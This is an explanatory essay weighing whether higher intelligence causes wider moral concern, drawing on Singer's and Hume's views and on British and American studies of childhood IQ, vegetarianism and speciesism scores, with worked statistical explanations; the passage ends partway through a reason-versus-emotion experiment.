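# Does Intelligence Cause Wider Moral Concern? What Attitude Correlations Can Show

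## The claim, and what it takes to support it

Psychologists measure intelligence with tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and pattern-finding. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call what the tests measure in common general intelligence, or g. An IQ score expresses it on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115. Moral concern means giving weight to another being's interests for that being's own sake. A person's moral circle is the set of beings for whom they have moral concern. It may include only family and friends, or extend to foreigners or to animals such as pigs.

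Several studies link higher test scores to vegetarianism, lower prejudice or socially liberal views, and some writers conclude that greater intelligence causes wider moral concern. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Decline of Violence*, wrote that perhaps humans "have been getting nicer because they have been getting smarter", and cited the attitudes of better reasoners as partial evidence. Michael Shermer, in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, went further and said the improvement is real.

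Both rely on the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next during the twentieth century. But Pinker himself says that the rise is concentrated in abstract reasoning, not general intelligence. Tests measure this skill with questions such as what a pound and an inch have in common. The historical argument also compares generations, whereas the attitude studies mostly compare people of the same generation. A society could become kinder as its schools spread abstract thinking, even if its most intelligent members were no kinder than anyone else.

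### Singer's argument from reason

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gave the best reason to expect such an effect. He starts with social animals that already help their kin and repay favours. Once our ancestors could talk, they could ask one another "Why did you do that?", and the answer had to satisfy the group. A woman who takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers can't justify the difference just by saying that she gains in one case and loses in the other, because nobody else has any reason to accept that. A warrior might do better by saying that skill in battle earns a bigger share. That reason is self-serving, but it also binds him, because he would lose his claim to the bigger share if his fighting skills failed.

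The same demand applies beyond the group. Suppose a man grants that "it benefits me" does not justify an act to his fellow villagers, and then defends a raid on the next valley because it benefits his society. He is relying on the kind of reason he has just rejected, with "my society" in place of "me". Singer thinks that people, insofar as they reason, will not accept this conflict in their beliefs, and he applies the same argument to species. He extends it only to sentient beings, those able to feel, because imagining oneself as a felled tree yields "a perfect blank". Equal consideration allows different treatment. A mouse has no interest in education or in plans for the future, but its pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human.

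Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. People who began to count for practical purposes did not know that counting would lead to irrational numbers. Thomas Hobbes saw a theorem in Euclid and swore it was impossible, then followed the proof back until he reached axioms he could not reject.

Singer asks why natural selection has not eliminated kindness to strangers, which puts the giver at a disadvantage and brings nothing in return. He answers that the ability to reason and the ability to see the reasons for wider concern are "essentially the same ability", and that reasoning is far too useful for natural selection to eliminate. If so, people who reason better might be expected to see those reasons better too, and higher intelligence test scores should go with wider moral concern.

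That last inference is shaky. Singer also says that anyone who can reason adequately can grasp the impartial standpoint, which sounds like a threshold. If nearly every adult meets it, a person with an IQ of 130 has no advantage in grasping that standpoint over a person with an IQ of 100. He also says that his argument about the rational basis of ethics concerns the morality that "us" collectively, as a group reasoning together, would arrive at, and he treats what is rational for an individual as a separate question. He did later connect the escalator with rising IQ scores, in a 2012 column that a Shanghai newspaper ran as *Evolved humans more rational and less violent than ever before*. Still, his thesis is about centuries of public argument, and we need extra assumptions to predict from it who will score high on a questionnaire about animals.

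The philosophy also has a gap, which Singer himself pointed out in an afterword to the 2011 edition. A clever person may well grasp sooner that their interests are one set among many, but that fact alone does not establish the moral judgement that their interests are no more important than anyone else's. Even people who accept the judgement can disagree about what follows from it. Someone can hold that pushing a stranger to his death is always wrong, however many lives it would save, and still be impartial, because the rule would apply even if one of the lives lost were their own. Singer had argued that giving equal weight to everyone's preferences was the position that remained once people gave up on objective moral truths, but he withdrew that argument.

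### Intelligence in the service of other ends

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason shows people how to get what they want but cannot by itself give them new wants. On this view, a more intelligent person is better at achieving his goals, which may include having a clear conscience. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning mostly comes after a gut reaction, to justify it. An intelligent person who likes bacon can use his reasoning to conclude that pigs have a moral claim on him, or that they don't, on the grounds that pigs barely suffer, that farm animals would never have lived without the trade, or that one shopper makes no difference. The orthogonality thesis generalizes this view, claiming that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

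Singer grants much of this and notes that some swindlers reason brilliantly. But he replies that using a tool can change what people want from it, as when people built cars for transport and then began driving for pleasure. Similarly, people who learn to argue impartially in public may come to dislike the gap between what they say and what they do. He also describes ways to ease that discomfort without behaving any better. A person can adopt an implausible belief that reconciles the two, lose interest in the subject, or profess one set of principles in public and follow another in private. Whether intelligence helps people more with closing the gap or with hiding it is an empirical question.

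Pinker answers Hume differently. He assumes that reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can hurt them and can follow their arguments. Anyone in that position who says "it's bad for you to hurt me" is committed to accepting that it's bad for him to hurt others. This explains fairly well why equals would agree not to hurt each other, but it gives them little reason to spare a chicken, which cannot follow an argument and poses no threat. Pinker also argues that better thinking gets rid of false beliefs that excuse cruelty, such as the belief that animals feel nothing. That argument could apply to chickens, but only for a person who already minds causing pain.

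If Singer's view is right, people who score higher on intelligence tests should tend to have wider moral circles more or less everywhere. If Hume's is right, whether their circles are wider or narrower depends on what people already want and what those around them admire. A positive correlation in one country in one decade is consistent with both views.

### Four steps from a survey to the claim

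It takes four steps to argue from survey data that more intelligent minds in general will care more widely, and the argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

1. A correlation exists: people with higher test scores really do differ in the attitudes or habits in question, by enough to matter.
2. The correlation is causal: the difference in intelligence produces the difference in attitudes.
3. The thing measured is concern for weaker beings, for their own sake, rather than a health fad, a political loyalty or good manners.
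4. The relationship holds for minds unlike the ones that researchers sampled.

A study can provide excellent evidence on one of these points and none on the others. Most of the public argument has been about whether the correlation exists, which is the easiest of the four to establish.

### Reading a correlation

For each person, a hypothetical survey records their parents' social class, their IQ at age ten, how much education they completed, and whether they eat meat at age thirty. All the numbers that follow are invented.

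When both measures run along a scale, such as IQ and a score for attitudes to animals, researchers usually report the correlation, r, which describes how closely the two move together. It runs from -1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. Its square is the share of variance that the two have in common, which is 4 per cent when r is 0.2. With that correlation, the best guess for someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the mean, is an attitude score a fifth of a standard deviation above average, or about the 58th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve. Many people with high IQs would still have below-average attitude scores.

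For yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone is vegetarian, researchers tend to use the odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when a predictor rises by a stated amount. If 4 people in 100 are vegetarian, the odds are 4 to 96. With an odds ratio of 1.5 for every 15 IQ points, the odds among people who score 15 points higher are 6 to 96, which means about 5.9 per cent are vegetarian. The increase is large as a ratio but small as a head count, since 94 per cent of the higher scorers still eat meat. The odds ratio also depends on the stated amount, so the same relationship gives an odds ratio of 2.25 for every 30 points.

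Neither number shows why the two things go together. An obvious possibility is that parental class is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither causes the other. Suppose 1,000 children come from professional families and 1,000 from the families of manual workers. In the professional families, 60 per cent of the children score high and 10 per cent become vegetarian. In the other families, 20 per cent score high and 2 per cent become vegetarian. Within each group, high and low scorers are equally likely to become vegetarian. Across all the children, 8 per cent of the high scorers are vegetarian, against 4.7 per cent of the low scorers. That is an odds ratio of about 1.8, even though IQ has no effect. Adjusting for class means comparing children only with others from the same kind of family, and the gap then disappears.

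Now suppose 2,000 children all come from the same social class, and half are high scorers and half low. Because of their scores, 60 per cent of the high scorers go to university, compared with 20 per cent of the low scorers. University changes eating habits, so 10 per cent of graduates become vegetarian, compared with 2 per cent of non-graduates. As a result, 6.8 per cent of high scorers and 3.6 per cent of low scorers are vegetarian. This time IQ has caused the entire difference. Yet if a researcher compares graduates with graduates, and non-graduates with non-graduates, the gap disappears just as it did before.

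Education here is a mediator, a step on the causal path from one thing to another. Nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes it from a confounder. The difference lies in which way the arrows run:

```
Confounder:   child's IQ  <---  parental class  --->  diet
Mediator:     child's IQ  --->  education       --->  diet
```

Adjusting for parental class removes bias because it takes out an association between IQ and moral concern that IQ did not cause. Adjusting for the person's own education also removes bias, but it may remove part of IQ's effect too, because IQ may affect moral concern through education.

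Real cases are more complicated, partly because parents' class also affects how long their children stay in education. A father's job title is a crude measure of home life, so adjusting for it doesn't remove the influence of what it misses, such as the books in the house or what the family said about animals. Adjusting for education can itself create an association, because low scorers who reached university may have got there through unusual curiosity, which could also affect their diet. Education after a test at age ten cannot have affected the score, but schooling probably raises the scores of people tested as adults, in which case it may be a confounder.

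If intelligence widens moral concern by getting people into university, that also supports Singer's view less than it might seem to. The wider concern would count as an effect of intelligence, since a higher score got the student in. But the student may have stopped eating meat because their flatmates had, without ever reasoning about pigs.

The remaining possibility is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Perhaps something in a vegetarian diet changes test performance, or people who worry about animals read more and so have larger vocabularies. Testing children at ten and asking about their diet at thirty makes this much less likely, except for those who were already vegetarian at ten. Researchers have to address all these alternatives by argument because they can't assign IQ at random. The historical version of the claim is even harder to support.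 In *Swords into Syllogisms*, published in The New Atlantis, a critic of Pinker's longer book on violence doubted that such entangled forces could yield more than "tantalizing correlations".

### What the answers measure, and whose they are

Even if the causal step holds, the measures may not reflect moral concern. A person can give up meat to lower their cholesterol without becoming more concerned about animals. Questionnaires are subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good instead of the true one. This is a particular problem here because more intelligent people may be better at spotting the answer that looks good.

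Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) describes a field with no consensus definition of intelligence, in which some theorists emphasise moral reasoning, others behaviour and others feeling. When studies measure moral reasoning, part of any correlation with intelligence may arise because the scoring favours people with better verbal and reasoning abilities. Singer raised this concern about the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of children's moral stages, even though that account suited Singer's own argument. Shermer uses a broader measure and counts support for free trade as evidence, on the ground that abstract thinkers see foreigners as potential trading partners. But valuing someone as a trading partner is different from valuing that person's interests for their own sake, and it does not benefit a being with nothing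 to trade.

Psychologists rely heavily on WEIRD samples, meaning research participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. If intelligent people mainly adopt whatever the educated people around them approve of, the correlation could shrink or change sign in a place where educated people approve of something else. Singer, by contrast, writes that the standards of rational, social beings should tend towards impartiality wherever they live, even in a remote galaxy, though he allows that the forces holding them back could be much stronger or weaker than ours. His argument depends on those beings being social, since it begins with creatures who had to justify themselves to one another over a pile of nuts. Everyone who answers a survey is descended from such creatures, so the surveys can't show whether intelligence would widen moral concern without that social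 history.

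## Childhood IQ and adult vegetarianism in Britain

Children who do well on intelligence tests have less heart disease as adults, and researchers aren't sure why. In *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (2007), Gale, Deary and colleagues tested one possible reason, that brighter children are more likely to give up meat. They were studying health, but many people give up meat for the sake of animals, so the result also bears on whether intelligence widens moral concern.

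Gale and colleagues used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Great Britain between 5 and 11 April 1970. At age ten the children took four tests, in which they defined words, said what words had in common, repeated strings of digits and completed visual patterns. A weighted sum of the four scores accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in them. The researchers took this sum as their measure of g and converted it to the IQ scale. At thirty, the cohort members told an interviewer whether they were vegetarian and, if so, what kind of diet they followed.

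The cohort began with 17,198 births. At thirty, 11,204 people answered a question about diet, and 8,170 of them, just under half of the original cohort, also had an IQ score from age ten. Those who took part at thirty had scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher at ten than those who didn't. This difference would badly distort the result only if the link between IQ and diet were very different among those who dropped out.

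Only 366 of the 8,170, or 4.5 per cent, said they were vegetarian. At age ten, the vegetarian men had an average IQ of 106.1, compared with 100.6 for other men, and the vegetarian women had an average of 104.0, compared with 99.0 for other women.

### How much difference five points makes

Gale and colleagues report an odds ratio for adult vegetarianism of 1.38 for every 15 additional points of childhood IQ. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.24 to 1.53. This range excludes 1, which would mean no association, so chance is a poor explanation.

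If the rate of vegetarianism at an IQ of 100 was the same as in the whole cohort, 4.5 per cent, the odds were 4.5 to 95.5, or 0.047. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.38 gives odds of 0.065 at an IQ of 115, which is an expected rate of 6.1 per cent (0.065 divided by 1.065). Another 15 points raises the expected rate to 8.2 per cent. So even at an IQ of 130, which about 2 people in 100 reach, roughly 92 per cent would not be vegetarian.

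The gap also converts into a correlation. When one of the two measures is a yes or a no, r is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, multiplied by the square root of the share who say yes times the share who say no:

r ≈ (5 / 15) × √(0.045 × 0.955) ≈ 0.07

Squaring 0.07 gives 0.005, so childhood IQ and vegetarianism have about half a per cent of their variance in common.

That figure understates the link a little, because r can't get very high when one answer is so rare. If the vegetarians had been exactly the 366 highest scorers in the cohort, r would still have been only about 0.46. One way around this is to assume that everyone is ready to give up meat to some degree, and that the vegetarians are the 4.5 per cent who are readiest. If that readiness follows a bell curve, it correlates with childhood IQ at about 0.15, which still accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance.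 The two groups' scores also overlap heavily. If the vegetarians' scores followed a bell curve, more than a third of them scored below 100.

### Class, qualifications and the home

The vegetarians differed from everyone else in more than IQ. Vegetarianism was more common among women (6.4 per cent) than men (2.4 per cent). The rate was 5.6 per cent for people whose parents had professional or managerial jobs and 3.3 per cent for those whose parents did unskilled work. It rose most steeply with the person's own qualifications, from 1.4 per cent of those with none to 10.1 per cent of those with a higher degree. It hardly varied with earnings. Gale and colleagues adjusted for most of these factors, first separately and then together.

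| Adjusted for | Odds ratio per 15 IQ points | 95% confidence interval | Change in the association (log-odds scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.38 | 1.24 to 1.53 | starting point |
| Sex | 1.42 | 1.28 to 1.59 | up 9% |
| Parental class | 1.35 | 1.21 to 1.51 | down 7% |
| Current class | 1.29 | 1.15 to 1.45 | down 21% |
| Qualifications | 1.16 | 1.03 to 1.30 | down 54% |
| All of these | 1.20 | 1.06 to 1.36 | down 43% |

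The last column compares the natural logarithms of the odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1, which means no association, has a logarithm of 0, so the proportional fall in the logarithm shows what share of the association an adjustment removes. Adjusting for parental class lowers the logarithm from 0.322 (an odds ratio of 1.38) to 0.300 (1.35), which removes about 7 per cent of the association. Adjusting for qualifications lowers it to 0.148, which removes more than half.

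Adjusting for sex makes the association stronger. The girls had scored about a point and a half lower than the boys but were much more likely to become vegetarian, so analysing the sexes together hides some of the link. This is probably why the odds ratio is higher after adjusting for everything (1.20) than after adjusting for qualifications alone (1.16). An odds ratio of 1.20 for each extra 15 IQ points corresponds to a rise in the rate of vegetarianism from 4.5 to about 5.4 per cent.

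The large drop after adjusting for qualifications has two possible explanations. Qualifications may be a mediator, taking bright children to universities and jobs where more people are vegetarian. In that case 1.20 understates the effect of IQ, and the right figure is closer to 1.4. Or qualifications may reflect differences that existed before the children took the IQ tests. Children whose parents read to them and argue with them at dinner may score higher, stay in education longer and later give up meat, without the higher scores causing the vegetarianism. In that case 1.4 is too high, and even 1.20 may be, since exam results are an imperfect measure of upbringing.

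Some of the cohort had also reported their diet at 16, and those who were already vegetarian had scored 4.1 points higher at ten than those who weren't. This counts against the idea that university life explains the whole link, because students in Britain don't normally start university until they are about 18. Something else seems to have connected high scores with vegetarianism while they were still at school, perhaps their own thinking, their friends or their parents.

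The 7 per cent figure for parental class may understate the influence of family background, because the measure only sorts one parent's job, usually the father's, into four broad groups. For 11 per cent of the sample, the parents' class is unknown. The professional and managerial group covers more than a quarter of the sample and could include both a university lecturer and the manager of an abattoir. Gale and colleagues didn't adjust for the parents' education, intelligence, politics or cooking. Statisticians call the bias that remains after this kind of adjustment residual confounding. If job titles captured only a fifth of the relevant family influence, a perfect measure might remove about a third of the association.

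Other British research suggests that parents' education affects diet in ways that a ranking by income or class would miss. In *Do Executive Function and Impulsivity Predict Adolescent Health Behaviour*, a study of a later cohort, adolescents whose mothers had degrees ate more fruit and vegetables than those whose mothers had only a basic school certificate, by 0.37 on a standardized scale. The gap between the richest and poorest fifths of households was less than half as large. The analysis controlled for the adolescents' intelligence, so the mothers' education wasn't simply a proxy for it.

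Vegetarianism can go with more education but less prosperity. In UK Biobank, a large study of middle-aged and older adults, *Anthropometric and physiologic characteristics in white and British Indian vegetarians and nonvegetarians* found that white vegetarians were more educated than white regular meat-eaters but lived in poorer areas. *Plant-based dietary patterns and ultra-processed food consumption* found the same combination in about 200,000 UK Biobank participants. If vegetarians tend to come from educated families that aren't especially well off, adjusting for class on a single scale from high to low could remove very little of the family's influence, even if that influence was large. Comparing siblings would control for much more of the home environment, but a cohort born in a single week has hardly any siblings apart from twins.

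The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa did adjust for parents' education, in a 2010 blog post later republished by YourTango as *What Science Says About Whether Vegetarians Or Meat-Eaters Are The Most Intelligent*. He used an older British cohort, born in March 1958, whose members took eleven tests at three ages before 16 and reported their diet at 42. The vegetarians had a mean childhood IQ of 109.1, against 100.9 for the meat-eaters. He says the link survived adjustment for both parents' education, class at birth, and the person's own education, income and religion, among other things. An extra 15 points of childhood IQ raised the odds of vegetarianism by 37 per cent among women and 48 per cent among men. These are presumably the adjusted figures, because an eight-point gap in mean IQ would imply an unadjusted rise of around 70 per cent per 15 points.

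This is useful evidence that the British link isn't just a product of crude class measures, but it is only a blog post and gives no margins of error. A critic who reproduced the original in *Why Vegetarians Are More Intelligent than Meat Eaters* (2011) complained that it was "unreferenced".

Kanazawa found a much weaker link in America. In Add Health, a survey of Americans born between 1974 and 1983, vegetarians had averaged an IQ of 101.5 and meat-eaters 99.3. The link disappeared once he adjusted for the mother's or father's education, or for religion. Kanazawa thinks that intelligent people are drawn to habits that were unfamiliar to our distant ancestors, which ought to apply to Americans too, and he writes that the reason for the difference is "not at all clear" to him. The American result is also a problem for Singer's escalator, since reasoning should lead the same way in both countries.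 It fits more easily with Hume's view that clever people's choices depend on what they and those around them already value. But the British and American samples also come from different generations, so the contrast may not be due to country.

Even the link between vegetarianism and education varies between studies. Gale and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which four studies recorded education. Vegetarians were better educated in two of them and less educated in the other two.

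### Which came first

Giving up meat is very unlikely to have raised the children's test scores, because most of the adult vegetarians seem to have given it up after the tests. Gale and colleagues had reports of diet at 16 for 3,795 of the participants. Of those in this group who were vegetarian at 30, only 32 per cent had been vegetarian at 16. Of the 16-year-old vegetarians, 95 per cent had given up meat between the ages of 11 and 16, after the tests. These figures suggest that only about 2 in 100 of the adult vegetarians were already vegetarian when they took the tests.

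A mother's diet might affect her child's brain before birth. *Vegetarian Diet during Pregnancy Is Not Associated with Poorer Cognitive Performance* compared the IQs of children aged six to seven. Those whose mothers were vegetarian early in pregnancy scored 3.4 points higher, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points lower to 10.3 points higher. That range is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the gap in the 1970 cohort. But hardly any of that cohort's vegetarians had been vegetarian at ten, so few can have grown up in vegetarian homes.

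Gale and colleagues also raise the possibility that a vegetarian diet later improved people's thinking and helped them earn their higher degrees, and they quote George Bernard Shaw in support. A later effect couldn't have changed IQ scores from age ten. But it would make adjusting for qualifications harder to defend, because qualifications would be partly a result of the diet.

The IQ scores came before the vegetarian diet, but some children may already have been concerned about animals when they were tested. A ten-year-old can worry about animals and still eat what her parents cook. If children like her also read more, they would do better at defining words, which was one of the four tests, and they would be more likely to stop eating meat years later. The timing also can't exclude an earlier common cause, which could be a home full of books, or a curious temperament that helps a child with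 puzzles at ten and makes her willing to try unfamiliar food at twenty.

### Diet as a measure of concern

Even if higher intelligence did lead some of these people to become vegetarian, we would need to know why they gave up meat to tell whether it also widened their moral circles. Gale and colleagues do not report their reasons.

Health is an obvious possible explanation, and the researchers started from it. They noted that people with higher scores are less likely to take up smoking, and suggested that the ability to reason affects how people respond to information about risk. Richards, Stephen and Mishra's *Health returns to cognitive capital in 1946 cohort*, which summarizes published findings on childhood ability and later health in the British cohorts, reports that higher childhood ability in the 1970 cohort went with healthier eating in general as well as with vegetarianism. So some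 of the high scorers may have cut out meat for their health.

Some evidence also suggests an ethical motive. Among the vegetarians, 17 per cent worked in education, compared with 9 per cent of other people, and more of them worked for charities or local government. Half of them agreed that the government should redistribute income, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Among men, the figures were 61 and 42 per cent. Gale and colleagues suggest that ethics may have shaped both diet and choice of career, which would explain why the vegetarians earned no more than anyone else despite being so well qualified. Researchers have also linked higher childhood IQ in this cohort to less prejudice against human groups. But the figures on jobs and politics compare all the vegetarians with everyone else, so they don't show that the vegetarians with high scores were the ones with ethical motives. A person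 can also pick up a diet, a career and a view on redistribution from the same group of friends.

A third of the self-described vegetarians (123 of 366) ate fish or chicken, and their childhood IQs were no different from those of the vegetarians who ate neither. Excluding them changed the fully adjusted odds ratio only from 1.20 to 1.19. If intelligence made people vegetarian by helping them see what follows from caring about animals, the stricter vegetarians should have scored higher. Someone who replaces beef with chicken probably increases the number of animals killed for their meals, because one cow yields as much meat as many chickens. Gale and colleagues suggest that vegetarianism is a continuum and that people who still eat fish or chicken have less of the same trait. But if IQ drove that trait, we'd expect them to have scored a little lower than the strict vegetarians.

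The nine vegans had an average childhood IQ of 95.1, nearly ten points below the other vegetarians. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would turn up about one time in 25. But the average of nine people is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, and the researchers advise caution. In the UK Biobank comparison of white participants, the 378 vegans, like the vegetarians, were more educated than regular meat-eaters. The results for these nine people therefore don't establish that those who take concern for animals furthest are less intelligent.

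Fashion is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the University of Southampton's press release for the study, *Children with a high IQ are more likely to become vegetarian*, Gale suggested that brighter children may grow up to think more about what they eat. Her co-author Ian Deary, the only one of the four researchers who had never been a vegetarian, warned that the link might not be causal and that vegetarianism might be one of several "more or less arbitrary cultural choices that clever people make".

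*Intelligence and Dietary Habits* (Csák and Ujma, 2025) found some support for Deary's suspicion. Csák and Ujma surveyed 587 members of Mensa, a society for people with IQs of 130 or above, in Hungary, Germany and the United Kingdom. Only the German members ate less meat than the comparison group, by about 850 grams a month. The British members ate more fish and seafood, and the Hungarians ate more goose liver and chicken liver. Members in all three countries consumed fewer plant-based drinks. Csák and Ujma conclude that the differences seem "informed more by fashion than health". The differences don't seem to reflect much concern for animals either.

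It isn't a strong study, however. The comparison group was 196 people recruited online, only 24 of whom lived in the United Kingdom. Their average age was 31, against 49 for the Mensa members. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but people who join Mensa may be unusual in ways unrelated to their IQ. Csák and Ujma also compared how much people ate of each food but didn't test whether the members were more often vegetarian.

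Some vegetarians do act out of concern for animals. Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, surveyed 385 American adults about their childhood diets. Of the 111 who had chosen vegetarianism as children in a meat-eating family, 92 gave animal welfare as their motive and 4 gave health. These 111 also scored lower on speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. They averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.19 for those who had eaten meat as children.

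The same self-chosen vegetarians did no better than the childhood meat-eaters on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and check an answer that comes to mind too easily. One of its four questions is what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place (second, not first). The vegetarians averaged 2.16 correct answers and the meat-eaters 2.29. Wilks and colleagues also tested 236 children aged 8 to 11 and again found no difference in cognitive reflection between vegetarians and meat-eaters.

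This is only limited evidence against the idea that better thinking leads people to give up meat, because the test was weak. Four questions can't measure anyone very precisely, and the answers weren't very consistent with one another. Trick questions are also only a partial measure of intelligence. The test could easily have missed a difference as small as the British one, a third of a standard deviation in IQ. The sample was also a problem, because the researchers had recruited partly through vegetarian groups online, and 101 of the 177 childhood meat-eaters had since become vegetarian. Excluding the participants recruited through those groups didn't change the result for cognitive reflection.

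The children's motives were more mixed than those the adults remembered. Among the children who had chosen the diet themselves, 56 per cent named animal welfare, compared with 83 per cent of the adults looking back. Wilks and colleagues suggest that some of the adults may have credited themselves with a moral motive afterwards. They also think being vegetarian may itself change people's values, so that someone who stops eating meat for any reason comes to care more about animals. In that case, a British vegetarian of thirty could have a wide moral circle and a high childhood IQ even though she first gave up meat to save money.

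## Speciesism scores and American surveys on animal rights

People give up meat for so many reasons that diet is a poor guide to moral concern. Psychologists can also ask people directly how much animals matter. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the Speciesism Scale. People rate how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with six claims:

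- Animals always count for less than humans, morally speaking.
- Humans have a right to use animals in any way they like.
- It is acceptable to keep animals in circuses to entertain people.
- It is acceptable to trade animals as if they were possessions.
- Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as a right to life.
- It is acceptable to do medical experiments on animals that we wouldn't do on any human.

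Agreeing with the claim about chimpanzees lowers a person's score, and agreeing with any of the others raises it. The 1,108 Americans who answered online averaged 3.64, slightly on the disagreeing side of neutral.

Caviola and colleagues started with 27 statements and tried to exclude any that mixed values with facts. For example, someone may wrongly believe that pigs suffer less than dogs without thinking that a pig's pain matters less than the same pain in a dog. The odd wording of the last claim has a similar purpose. Some people who reject speciesism would accept a painful experiment on an animal or a human if it saved enough lives, while others would never accept either. Both groups should object to doing to an animal what they wouldn't do to any human.

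The scale gives stable results. When 333 people filled it in twice, four weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.88. Opinions about whether it is wrong to eat fish, eggs or meat formed a separate cluster, which correlated with speciesism at only -0.35, so evidently many people who say that animals matter still eat meat.

### Donations, feedback and snacks

Speciesism scores also predict some choices. In one study, 140 Americans divided 100 points between pairs of charities. They were not giving their own money, but they knew that the researchers would donate $100 in proportion to everyone's answers. On average they gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals. They gave 72 to a charity for severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to one for chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent and about equally able to suffer. People with higher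 speciesism scores gave more points to the humans. In the choice between humans and animals, the scores explained a further 17 per cent of the variance in donations beyond age, sex, income, empathy and beliefs about animals' minds.

In another study, 99 students at a British university filled in the Speciesism Scale and, a few minutes later, chose one of two organisations to give written feedback to. The 33 who chose a group seeking legal rights for chimpanzees averaged 2.73 on the scale, and the 66 who chose shelters for homeless people averaged 3.31. The students then picked a free snack. Those who took beef jerky or pork crackling averaged 3.47, against 2.98 for those who took peanuts or rice crackers. The snack comparison was exploratory, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for other traits. Some students may have chosen an organisation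 or a snack to match the answers they had just given on the scale.

A low speciesism score doesn't guarantee a wide moral circle. The students who helped the chimpanzees reported less concern for people in trouble than those who helped the shelters (5.18 against 5.58 on a seven-point scale), and they were more inclined to rank some human groups above others. The speciesism scale mostly measures how far below humans a person places animals, so someone who cares little about either can still score low.

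### What goes with speciesism

Caviola and colleagues gave the scale to 242 Americans online, along with several other questionnaires. One measured social dominance orientation, the belief that some groups should stand above others. Another measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. This is a thinking style, not an ability, and people rated themselves on 40 statements about it.

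| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Correlation with social dominance orientation held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | -0.46 | -0.31 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | -0.17 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.10 | |
| Education | -0.02 | |

Speciesism correlates far more strongly with empathy and views about hierarchy than with education or open-mindedness. Men also scored higher on speciesism than women (3.82 versus 2.91).

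The open-mindedness result bears on Singer's argument because people who are willing to question their own beliefs ought to be more likely to follow an argument for wider concern. But its p-value was about 0.01, and the researchers required one below 0.006 for statistical significance. A p-value below 0.006 means that, if there were no real link, a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would turn up less than 6 times in 1,000. The researchers set this threshold by dividing the usual 5 per cent by nine, because they were testing nine correlations. If none of the nine links was real and the tests were independent, the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37 per cent of the time.

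Missing such a strict threshold isn't evidence that there is no link. Taken alone, the correlation of -0.17 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about -0.29 to -0.04, so the link is probably real but could be tiny.

The correlation also fell away to 0.05 once the researchers held social dominance orientation constant, which roughly means comparing people who are equally fond of hierarchy. If S stands for speciesism, O for open-mindedness and D for social dominance orientation, the calculation is:

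partial r = (r_SO − r_SD × r_OD) / √((1 − r_SD²) × (1 − r_OD²))

Here speciesism correlates at -0.17 with open-mindedness (r_SO) and at 0.42 with social dominance orientation (r_SD). For the result to be 0.05, open-mindedness and social dominance orientation must correlate at about -0.5. Multiplying 0.42 by -0.5 gives -0.21, more than enough to account for the original -0.17. So in this sample, open-minded people were less speciesist only to the extent that they were less keen on hierarchy.

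Open-minded thinking may still affect speciesism. Perhaps listening to other people's arguments makes someone doubt that any group belongs on top, including humans over animals. Social dominance orientation would then be a mediator, and holding it constant would remove the effect that Singer's argument predicts. Or perhaps a strict upbringing makes people fond of hierarchy, which makes them both less open-minded and more speciesist. Social dominance orientation would then be a confounder. The social dominance and speciesism questionnaires also overlap, since one has items on whether some groups of people are inferior and the other has items on whether animals count for less. People answered everything in a single sitting, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

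The education result also doesn't rule out a link between intelligence and speciesism. With 242 people, the 95 per cent interval around -0.02 runs from about -0.15 to 0.11. If intelligence correlates with education at 0.5, and education is related to speciesism only through intelligence, a correlation of -0.2 between intelligence and speciesism would produce a correlation of -0.1 between education and speciesism, which is inside the interval. A correlation of -0.2 would be stronger than the British one between childhood IQ and vegetarianism, which was about 0.07. Researchers would need about 1,600 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07.

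### Encouraging people to use reason

Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, ran experiments to find out what happens when people change how they think, which questionnaires can't show. They told some participants that many people believe reason leads to good decisions, and encouraged them to rely on it. They gave other participants the same message about emotion.

In the first experiment, 660 Americans then chose which of two beings to save. Some chose between a human and a highly intelligent chimpanzee, and others between a dog and a pig. The reason group favored the human more strongly than the emotion group did, averaging 6.42 versus 5.97 on a scale where 7 meant definitely saving the human. It favored the dog less strongly, averaging 5.23 versus 6.15 on the matching scale.

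The same thing happened when 508 people said how they would split $100 between two charities. The reason group gave about $73 to humans and the rest to animals, while the emotion group gave humans $55. When the choice was between dogs and pigs, the reason group gave dogs $63 and the emotion group gave them $74. Participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans should matter much more. They liked dogs far more than pigs but thought the two should matter almost equally. Donations followed moral opinions more closely in the reason group and affections more closely in the emotion group.

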